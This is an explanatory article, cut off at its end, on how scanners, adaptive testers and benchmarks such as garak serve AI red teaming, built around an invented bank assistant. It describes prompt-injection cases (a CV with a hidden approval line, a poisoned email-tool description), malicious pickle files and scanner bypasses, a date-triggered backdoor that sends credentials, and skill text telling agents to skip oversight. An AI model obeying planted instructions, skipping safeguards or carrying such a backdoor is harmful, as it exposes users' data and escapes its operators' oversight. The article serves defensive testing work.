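# How scanners, adaptive testing tools and benchmarks are combined in AI red teaming

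## What is an AI red-team assessment, and what kinds of tools does it use?

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. A red-team assessment is one bounded exercise in which testers agree on what they may attack, attack it, and report what they found. The system under attack, called the target, may be a bare model, an application built around one, or an agent that acts through other software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers taking part. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, includes unforeseen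 behaviour and risks of misuse among the flaws that testers look for.

Writers disagree about how much more the term covers. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes the red teaming of language models as manual, exploratory work, in which automation mostly serves to give human testers ideas. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that it should start before anything is built, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research, found the meaning of the term unsettled, and warned that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Automation has since made the term less clear, because a tool that sends thousands of prepared prompts looks a lot like a benchmark, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. In April 2025,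 ISO/IEC registered a work item for a specification that would standardize the terminology, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. For now, a company that says it "red-teamed" its model tells readers very little unless it also says who attacked what, and how.

The term "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, and in Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation the red team played the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer systems in the 1980s. Researchers in a separate field, adversarial machine learning, studied how to fool models with crafted inputs, such as altered images that made a classifier take a stop sign for a speed limit sign. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*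 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for ordinary security holes and to attack such classifiers. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, attention moved to language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

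Computer security and AI research have not fully merged. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared the stages of work described in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on older cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning, vulnerability analysis or the planning that precedes an engagement. These counts cover only what researchers write up, and working teams may well do more.

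### How it differs from other kinds of testing

AI red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. Most of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describe assessors who try to get round a system's security features. AI red teamers do this too, but they also look for failures in which no security feature breaks. For instance, Bullwinkel and colleagues posed as a user in distress in long conversations with a chatbot to see whether its replies could do harm. A small code change can often fix a conventional security flaw, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise teams to recommend safeguards around the model rather than count on a repair of the model itself.

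Ordinary model evaluation measures how well a model does its job. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, calls this performance validation. Testers run the model on inputs that represent its intended use and compare the results with acceptance criteria. A fraud detector could pass such a test on last year's payments and still miss a thief who splits one large transfer into ten small ones. Safety benchmarks are closer to red teaming because their inputs include harmful requests, but they only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Microsoft's team once wanted to know whether a language model could run a telephone scam by itself. They had no benchmark for this, so they connected the model to speech software and tried it. Such work takes far more human effort than running a benchmark, and its results are harder to compare across models.

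An assessment examines one version of a system for a limited time, so monitoring in production is needed to catch what users and attackers do that no tester thought of. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, perhaps including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. Attackers usually have to refine an attack over several tries, so repeated failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack.

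### The parts of a system that can fail

The running example is an invented bank that has built a customer support assistant on an open-weight language model, meaning one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. The bank runs the model on its own servers. When a customer types a question, the application searches a store of bank policies, product sheets and letters that customers have uploaded. It adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, along with the bank's standing instructions and the customer's question. The model then writes a reply, and it can also call a tool that sends email, for example to forward a form. Separately, a fraud classifier scores every payment for the likelihood of fraud, and high scores go to an investigator. The classifier is a classical model, an older kind that predicts or classifies but does not generate text.

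Five layers of this system can fail, each in a different way. The first is the model file, which the bank got from an unknown source and which may carry code that runs as soon as a program loads it. The second is the model's behaviour, meaning what it writes in response to its input. The third is the application, the code that assembles the input, filters the output and displays it. The fourth is the connected tools and data, here the document store and the email tool. The fifth is the infrastructure of servers, software libraries, passwords and logs. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) uses a similar division into application, model, infrastructure and data. Separating the model's file from its behaviour is useful because a tester needs different tools for each.

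Real attackers go after the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI, so a team that tests only the AI parts or only the ordinary software fails to imitate them. This is Sinha and colleagues' main argument for testing whole systems. In one Microsoft operation, the weakness was an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library, inside an AI video service. A crafted video file could make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders should not reach, and testing prompts alone would not have revealed this. Another operation crossed several layers. The testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. Sinha and colleagues add that parts which are each safe alone can be unsafe in combination.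 Good controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts. For example, if an email tool can write only to the address on the customer's account, an attacker who fools the model gains much less.

### How a language model differs from a classical model as a target

The fraud classifier takes a payment and returns a score, normally the same score for the same payment. The bank eventually learns whether the payment was fraudulent. The characteristic attack is evasion, which means changing an input so that the model gets it wrong. A tester can usually tell whether the attack worked by comparing the model's answer with the true one.

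There is no such simple check for a language model. A harmful reply can take many forms, and most questions have no single correct answer to compare a reply with. The software also usually picks each next word partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that even after a tester finds a prompt that produces a harmful response, it remains unclear how often the prompt works, why it works, and whether everyone would call the result harmful. When they tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. OWASP accordingly asks testers to run attacks repeatedly and report how often each one succeeds, instead of a single pass or fail.

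Language models are also open to two kinds of attack that people often confuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or told it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. Prompt injection places instructions in the model's input that override those of its operator, here the bank. It works because the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents all reach the model as one stretch of text, and current models enforce no boundary between commands and material to read.

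Prompt injection is direct when the user types the instructions, and indirect when they arrive in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. David C gives the example of a job candidate who has no access to a recruiter's CV-scoring system but hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap, since injected text may itself contain a jailbreak. They need separate tests, though, because a model that reliably refuses criminal requests may still follow a polite instruction hidden in a customer's letter.

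### The threat model

Nobody can test for everything, so an assessment starts from a threat model, which defines who might attack, what access and aims they would have, and what would count as harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) treats the threat model as the choice that shapes all the others, because it determines which tests are in scope and how to judge the results.

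One threat model for the bank might describe an outsider who can get a letter into the document store but cannot log in to any of the bank's systems. The attacker wants another customer's account details, and harm occurs if the assistant emails them to anyone except that customer. From this, the testers know to plant their instructions in a letter rather than the chat window, and to check the outgoing mail to see whether the attack worked, regardless of what the assistant writes on the screen. The threat model should also record that the attacker can download the same open-weight model and practice attacks on it in private, which would not be possible with a closed commercial model.

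Ordinary users can trigger harm as well as attackers. In another of CSET's examples, users follow a general chatbot's false legal advice and are fined. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when an adversary has worked to extract it, and they criticize most safety research for assuming an adversary. For the bank, this suggests a second threat model, in which an ordinary customer asks about an overdraft and gets a confident wrong answer.

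### The kinds of tools

No single tool covers all five layers. The tools divide roughly by the question that a tester wants to settle.

| Kind | How it works | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| File scanner | Inspects model files, code or configuration without running the model | Is the downloaded model safe to load? |
| Fixed-probe scanner | Sends a prepared set of attacks to the running model and scores the replies | Which known attacks work on this target? |
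| Adaptive tester | Chooses its next attack in the light of the target's earlier replies | Can a persistent attacker succeed where a first attempt fails? |
| Benchmark | Applies a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule | How does this model compare with others? |
| Evaluation harness | Runs tests that the user supplies, against many kinds of target | Does the target withstand attacks written for this bank? |
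| Human testers | Explore the system, invent attacks and check results | What have the tools missed, and does it matter here? |

Every tool that attacks a running system also needs a judge, the component that decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a simple rule (does the reply contain an account number?), another AI model or a person. Most tools finish by reporting an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target, and found AI judges in more than half of the tools that ran tests. It found no discussion in the documentation of how reliable those judges' scores were. CSET gathered its sample through contacts among practitioners, and the sample doesn't cover every tool, but the findings are a good reason to check how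 a tool calculated its ASR.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which the success rate can mislead unless the attacks concern banking and finance. A chatbot that refuses all of a scanner's stock prompts about weapons or malware may still reveal a customer's balance.

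The word "static" often causes confusion here. In software security, static analysis means examining code without running it, but many writers on AI use "static" for a fixed list of prompts sent to a running model. Srivastava and colleagues use it both ways within a few paragraphs, for fixed test suites and for the analysis of model-generated code. A supplier that tells the bank its model "passed static testing" could therefore mean that somebody inspected the file or that the model refused a few hundred prepared requests, and passing one of these tests does not show that the model would pass the other. The names "file scanner" and "fixed-probe scanner" avoid the ambiguity.

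The table lists roles, and one product can fill several. CSET classes garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, as a benchmark-style tool because it works from a fixed set of prompts, although a tester would more often use it to find vulnerabilities than to rank models. Microsoft's open-source toolkit *PyRIT* offers automated scans, adaptive multi-turn attacks and human-led testing, according to its 2026 package page. Users can run it from the command line or a graphical interface, or build their own tests in Python. Knowing that testers "used PyRIT" is therefore not enough to tell which kind of testing they did.

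OWASP lists eight steps for an assessment. The testers first agree on objectives and scope, learn how the system works, identify threats and design attack scenarios, and only then attack. The bank's testers would sensibly scan the downloaded files before loading the model, then send it fixed probes to catch known weaknesses quickly. They would save adaptive attacks and human effort for whatever withstood the probes and for the routes through the document store and the email tool. The fraud classifier needs its own tests alongside these. Afterwards the testers confirm each weakness and write it up as a finding, with evidence, its severity and how often they could reproduce it. The bank decides what to fix first, and the testers repeat the attacks on the repaired system. The bank keeps the attacks that worked as regression tests and reruns them after every later change.

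## What can be found by inspecting files before a model is run?

A bank that downloads a language model needs to check the files for harmful code before loading it. Such code could let an attacker take over the bank's server before the model answers any questions. A file scanner can catch most known malware of this kind, but it cannot show how the model will behave when it runs.

### Why loading a model can run code

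A model in use is a collection of Python objects in memory, mostly large tables of weights. To save it, a program turns these objects into bytes that another program can use to rebuild them. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, stores a list of rebuilding instructions. A small interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine, runs the instructions in order. Most do harmless things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but a few can import almost any Python function on the computer and call it with inputs from the file.

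Machine-learning libraries use these instructions for legitimate purposes, such as calling the function that turns stored bytes into a table of weights. An attacker can use them to import Python's function for running operating-system commands and pass it a command. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that stole login credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

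Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to close this route. A safetensors file holds only the weights and their names and shapes. The loader copies the numbers into memory and executes no code from the file. Developers can convert a pickle model to safetensors, although *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises them to check that the model still performs as it did. Conversion normally requires loading the pickle once, so the bank should do it on an isolated machine.

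Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 45% contained a pickle model in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New publishers may well be moving to safer formats while the older files stay in use. Publishers also often leave the old pickle next to a converted model, and some add a pickle file of training settings to a model whose weights are in safetensors. The bank should therefore check every file in the download. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports loading vulnerabilities in two other Python tools, Keras and Skops, so pickle is not the only format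 that needs checking.

### How a scanner reads a model file

Suppose the bank's download is a file for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Such a file is usually an archive with one or more pickles inside, so the scanner first unpacks it to find them. It then reads the pickle instructions without executing them and identifies the functions and classes they would import. It compares these imports with a list and reports any that look dangerous.

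The best-known scanners differ mainly in the list they check imports against. Protect AI's ModelScan, which also reads the H5 and SavedModel formats, uses a blocklist of imports known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist of imports known to be safe and flags the rest. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on the models it hosts, uses both kinds of list.

Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a blocklist lets through any dangerous function its creators did not think of, and that Python has far too many libraries for anyone to list every such function. To support this, the company's engineers uploaded a malicious test file that the scanners on Hugging Face missed. An allowlist instead blocks harmless models that need an unusual import. To build theirs, the engineers went through 3,000 pickle files from popular repositories and allowed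 an import only if it could not run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch further objects or start a second round of unpickling.

Neither list can settle cases where a function has both good and bad uses. Many harmless image-recognition models in the YOLO family use a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, and attackers can use the same function. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious, yet ModelScan, Picklescan and Fickling flagged every one. Hugging Face had also labelled about a third of the scanned files "caution", a warning so common that users will probably learn to ignore it.

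### How well the scanners perform

Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless models and missed 9 of the malicious ones. Of those nine, five called functions that were not on ModelScan's blocklist, three fetched their harmful content only while loading, and one had its harmful content beyond the point where the scanner stopped reading. All but two of the malicious files came from collections that earlier scanners had helped to find. Malware that no scanner had caught therefore had little chance of entering the sample, so the true miss rate could be higher.

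Qin and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models and used it to compare the three scanners with their own, DITTO.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each tool could scan, so they overstate Picklescan's performance. The benchmark includes seven malicious files packed so that a machine-learning library would find the pickle inside but a scanner would not. None of the three older tools could scan them. The bank should count "could not scan" as a failed check.

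Fickling's result seems to conflict with a test by its maker, Trail of Bits, in which it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues attribute their result to Fickling's default allowlist, which permits little beyond basic Python types. Trail of Bits tested an allowlist made for machine-learning files, so both results may be right for the settings used. Anyone who reports a clean Fickling scan should say which allowlist was active.

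DITTO makes far fewer errors because it follows what happens to each import. It uses the machine-learning library to find the pickle, imitates the Pickle Machine without executing anything risky, and has a language model judge whether the steps that involve suspicious functions look like ordinary rebuilding. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the others. The result depends heavily on which language model is used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations such as a command that prints a message. The same team wrote the tool and the benchmark, which includes two attacks that the team had discovered.

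False alarms matter more than these percentages suggest, because malicious models are rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a different approach, which monitors what each model does as it is loaded. Researchers ran their tool on 77,974 Hugging Face models. It flagged 23, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. At the false-alarm rates in the table, Picklescan would flag roughly 22,000 harmless models in a collection of that size, and ModelScan would flag nearly 4,000. These are rough estimates, since the benchmark contains an unusual number of awkward files. Nobody checked the models that the monitoring tool passed, so its miss rate is unknown.

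Instead of relying on a scanner's warning, users can load models with a restricted loader, which blocks any import outside an allowlist. PyTorch now uses one by default. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, builds a separate allowlist for each library from its source code. It blocked the same 84 malicious models and 51 harmless ones. People work around these blocks. For example, the makers of the language library flair turned off PyTorch's restriction so that their models would load. Restricted loaders can also have flaws. Promptfoo's *Open sourcing ModelAudit*, which introduces a newer scanner for more than 42 formats, describes a critical flaw in PyTorch's loader that users can fix by upgrading.

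Attackers can study scanners, and researchers keep finding flaws in them. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reports four vulnerabilities that the maintainers had fixed by version 0.0.23, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports another three, all critical, that would let a malicious model through. According to GCVE's *Fickling has safety check bypass*, all of Fickling's safety checks passed files that used a certain sequence of instructions to call dangerous functions. The maintainers then added those functions to a blocklist, so even Fickling, which is known for its allowlist, partly depends on somebody having thought of the danger. Cisco engineers found that malformed pickles could crash the company's own scanner. The bank should keep its scanners up to date and scan again just before deployment, as the security writer Russ McRee advises, in case somebody has altered the stored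 file. It should also load any remaining pickle in an isolated environment that holds no passwords or customer data.

### Scanners for skills and tool descriptions

An agent also loads files that are dangerous because of the instructions they contain. A skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and settings that an agent reads when a task requires it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and an MCP server supplies a description of each tool for the model to read. If the bank connected its email tool through MCP, an attacker who could edit the description might add an instruction to copy every message to another address. Newer scanners search such text, and any code that comes with it, for suspicious passages.

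*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Two of the scanners, YARA and Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, match general patterns and were not made for skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
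| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| The researchers' own system | 68 | 5 |

The number of alerts is almost useless for telling malicious skills from harmless ones. OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised more alerts per harmless skill, on average, than per malicious one, presumably because ordinary developer tools also download files and read passwords. The researchers' system does better because it also runs each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment. There, an AI agent tries out the safe steps and records the unsafe ones without performing them. When their language model saw only the skill's text, it found 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. With the sandbox records added, it found 63 and flagged 5. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less fair, since the researchers' system used a much larger language model. Some of the skills labeled harmless came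 from a public list that nobody had checked independently.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a public library of skills for researchers, explains one kind of false alarm. Some of the scanner's rules flag a skill that reads a password and contacts a server as possible data theft. Many skills do this legitimately, using their own access key to call their own service. Of the 11 skills in the library with a critical alert, 8 declare such a key in their header. But another alert about data theft was genuine, and the maintainers fixed the problem, so the bank could not simply switch off every rule of this type.

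Scanners do much worse when the harmful text does not look like malware. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studied instructions that loosen human oversight, for example by telling an agent to skip a safeguard. Offline, Cisco's scanner flagged 1.6% of them and another tool, SkillSpector, flagged 28%. The researchers then asked the language model that the scanners can use about oversight instead of malice. It scored 0.65 on F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms with a maximum of 1, while the best scanner setup scored 0.36. Much of the failure therefore came from checking for malice. A well-meaning author can write "do not ask for confirmation", and a scanner that looks only for malice will let it pass. The bank would do better to write down what its own agents must never skip and have a model check skills against that list. Text-based scanning also fails when the instructions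 are in an image. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) ran five scanners on 36 skills with harmful instructions hidden in images, and none flagged more than 11.1%. Most of those alerts concerned material that was already in the clean versions.

The evidence on MCP servers is thinner, and the results depend on which part of the server a tool reads. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes an offline mode of Cisco's MCP scanner that matches patterns against tool descriptions and the inputs each tool accepts. This method cannot detect harmful code behind a harmless description. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a similar tool, mcp-scan, detected only four of the researchers' malicious servers, all four of which had poisoned descriptions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that detected 367 of 491 poisoned samples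 by inspection. On a separate set of nine vulnerable servers, inspection caught both Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript servers, whose language the scanner could not yet analyse properly. The scanner caught all nine when it ran them in a sandbox. Rules aimed at ordinary coding flaws can be more precise. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 4 false alarms among 41 flagged servers. None of these scans shows whether an agent would obey a planted instruction, which testers can learn only by attacking the running agent.

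### Inventories of models and data

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials adds the models, the datasets used to develop them, any base model they were fine-tuned from, and known limitations, in a form that programs can read. The bank can use this list to quickly find which of its systems contain a component that has turned out to be dangerous, such as the outdated video library in Microsoft's test, though the list does not detect attacks. If the list also records a cryptographic hash of each file (a short code that changes whenever the contents change), the bank can confirm that the model it runs is the one it scanned.

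In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued its first guidance on what these inventories should contain, adding to the existing minimum for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every inventory had the required basic fields, but the fields on limitations, safety risks and responsible use were often empty because publishers had not supplied the information. For a model from an unknown source, the bank should expect gaps in the entries that would help it decide whether to trust the model.

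### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase or a date. It is stored in ordinary weights, so a file scanner finds no suspicious import, and a safetensors file can contain it as easily as a pickle. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to send credentials to an attacker when the system date falls in 2026. The user sees the same reply whether or not the credentials are sent, and a test with an earlier date would not reveal the backdoor.

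Most methods for finding backdoors have to run the model, so they go beyond file inspection. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models that does not need to know the trigger in advance. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the scanner gets the model to leak examples from its training, then reconstructs the trigger from these examples, the model's output probabilities and its attention (the internal weighting of one part of the input against another). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce one fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, and recovered a working trigger in most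 but not all of them. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

Some methods give a human tester a clue to follow up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its technique on a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt starts with a deployment marker. The technique ranked phrases about being deployed highest. None of them triggered the backdoor, but a tester could use them to narrow the search for the trigger.

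A newer approach examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a test of a statistical rule that was fixed before the backdoors were built. In all 14 ordinary cases, the word that the rule ranked highest in the model's whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. Both models tested were small by current standards. The rule failed when the attacker trained the model to hide the signal, because other words then scored higher overall, although traces of the trigger remained in particular places in the weights. Earlier methods of this kind mostly learn from labelled examples of clean and poisoned models, which the bank is unlikely to have for its own model.

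No current method can therefore certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on the problem, calls for further work on detection and recommends several overlapping defences. The programme put more emphasis on mitigation in its later stages. For the bank, restricting the email tool is one such defence, because the restriction applies even if nobody finds the trigger.

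## How does a scanner with a fixed set of attacks test a language model?

After scanning the files, the bank can load its model on an isolated machine and attack it with a fixed-probe scanner, which sends the model prepared prompts. A widely used one is garak, a free tool from NVIDIA. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets to it and analysing the replies.

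### From prompt to score

A scan starts with a generator, the component that connects garak to the target. It can load a model onto the tester's own machine, call a commercial model over the internet or send messages to a complete application. If the bank connects garak to the model alone, the scan leaves out the bank's standing instructions and any filter on the output. Scanning the application as well would show how much those safeguards help.

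Each probe supplies prompts that test for one kind of weakness. One tests whether the model, when asked for code, recommends software packages that do not exist. An attacker could register such a name and publish malware under it. Other probes use well-known jailbreaks or try to get the model to repeat text from its training data. An optional component, called a buff, can reword the prompts first, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

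A detector then scores each reply from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it worked). Some detectors search for particular words. The one for invented packages looks up each name in the public index of Python packages. Others are classifiers for things like toxic text, and a few use another language model. The harness, which runs the whole process, pairs probes with detectors. By default, garak's harness uses the detectors listed in each probe and treats a score of 0.5 as the dividing line between a failed attack and a hit. Detectors make mistakes, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) studies how much garak's reported success rates depend on the choice of detector.

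The ROT13 probe is a harmless example. ROT13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "deny" becomes "qral". In a run that Derczynski and colleagues describe, the probe encoded a line from a pop song and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decode it, claiming the encoded text was a secure system message. The model answered with the original line, "You other brothers can't deny". The detector found an exact match and gave the reply a score of 1, so garak recorded a hit.

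Decoding a song lyric is harmless, but the same ability could let a model read an encoded forbidden request that its filter missed. A hit on this probe shows only that the model decoded the text and repeated it, and a weak model can pass because it cannot decode anything. In the paper introducing garak, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded prompts than an older, smaller GPT-3 model. The older model failed on only two encodings, one of which, quoted-printable, leaves plain English letters unchanged. garak now also has versions of these probes that encode an instruction and check whether the model acts on it. These are a better test of the danger, but a default run leaves them out.

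At the end, garak writes a full record of the run, a summary for reading in a browser and a "hit log" of the attacks that worked. The hit log from the GPT-3.5 run had 11,426 entries, more than anyone would read. The summary gives the ASR for each probe and detector, calculated over all replies. garak's *Reporting* explains that this can make a weakness look milder than it is, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If garak sends five prompts five times each and every prompt works exactly once, the ASR is 20%. garak therefore also reports the share of prompts that worked at least once, which in this example is 100%.

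### Exploring and benchmarking

Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be "pointless", because people can build a benchmark only for weaknesses they already know how to provoke, whereas a red team should discover new ones. They also argued that the same output can be a failure in one application and harmless in another, so an output is not a security problem if the operator has no policy against it. On this view, a scan shows which kinds of attack get which kinds of bad output from one target, and people then decide which results matter.

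The argument about context is convincing, but the argument about discovery is weaker for a tool made mostly of stock prompts, because these can only reveal weaknesses that somebody has already described. The bank discovers which of those weaknesses its own assistant has.

Since then, garak has also become more like a benchmark. garak's *Calibration* says its maintainers run the probes on a group of other recent models of various sizes, preferably open-weight, with no more than two from any provider. For each combination of probe and detector, they calculate the average pass rate (the share of replies in which the attack failed) and the standard deviation, which measures how much the models' pass rates vary. A target's Z-score is the difference between its pass rate and the average, divided by the standard deviation.

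Suppose the other models pass 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the bank's assistant passes 78% of the time. Its Z-score is (78 − 60) / 15 = 1.2, which counts as much better than average, even though 22% of the attempts worked. A good Z-score may mean only that the other models did badly, so it is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether an assistant is ready for customers. garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It combines grades by taking the lowest, because an average could hide a serious failure.

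### garak in late 2026

Version 0.18.0 of garak, current in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, about twice as many as the 2024 paper listed. They now cover attacks through images and audio, as well as output that could harm other software, such as a web page that displays the model's reply. New versions appear often, and Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* lists releases in May, August and September 2026.

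Some probes are adaptive. The 2024 version already had one in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, conversed with the target to provoke toxic replies. It drew toxic replies from all seven models that Derczynski and colleagues tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. In a newer probe, GOAT, an attacker model reasons about each reply before writing the next message.

For agents, garak has a probe called Agent Breaker. The tester lists the agent's tools in a file, or the probe prompts the agent to list them. An attacker model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model uses the reply to write another and tries it in a new conversation, by default up to five times per tool. The probe scores success from its conversation with the agent, so the testers would still have to check the outgoing mail when attacking the bank's email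 tool. Agent Breaker is off by default, so a standard garak scan report does not show that anyone tested the tools.

garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an attempt to fit scans to the application. It separates the technique of an attack, such as role-play, from the behaviour that the attacker wants, such as revealing a product key. A tester can then try one technique with many behaviours, or many techniques with one. The design also calls for checking whether the model shows the behaviour when someone asks for it plainly. If it does, a later "successful" jailbreak has bypassed nothing. This would put the 2024 argument about policies into practice, but the feature was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

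### Tests written for one application

The testing company Giskard makes a scan that starts from the user's description of the application. The example in Giskard's *Tune a Scan Run* is a bank's support agent that must refuse to give investment advice and never reveal another customer's data. A language model writes attacks to suit the description, and a language model also judges the replies. According to Giskard's *How the Scan Works*, a description as vague as "a chatbot" leads to generic attacks and a shallow report. Giskard also replays some public collections of harmful prompts, but passing those doesn't show whether the agent follows the bank's own rules.

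A second Giskard scan checks the assistant's answers against the bank's documents, such as its overdraft rules. Unlike a collection of jailbreaks, this scan addresses the bank's second threat model, in which an ordinary customer gets a confident wrong answer.

Test results are harder to compare over time when a model writes new tests for each run. Giskard warns that two runs without a fixed random seed and a saved set of tests will use different attacks, so a fix can seem to work when it did not. The company recommends generating the tests once, saving them and replaying them after each change. The tester then has a fixed set of attacks again, but one written for the assistant being tested.

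Giskard's software can also run garak, but with different settings. Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* lists a default set of six garak probes, and the software sends each prompt once instead of five times. If a probe fails to load, the software skips it without counting a failure, so a run with no failures may have tested very little. A claim that an assistant "passed garak" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which probes ran and how many times.

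CyberSecEval, a set of tests that Meta first released in 2023, examines the code a model writes. One part prompts the model to write or complete ordinary code, then uses a static analyser to search the result for known insecure patterns. Another part measures whether the model will help with cyberattacks, much like garak's malware probes, which check whether the model will write malicious code. A coding assistant could refuse every such request and still write insecure code for its users, so a company that relies on one needs the first kind of test as well. That test matters less for the bank's support assistant, which writes no code.

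### What a scan costs

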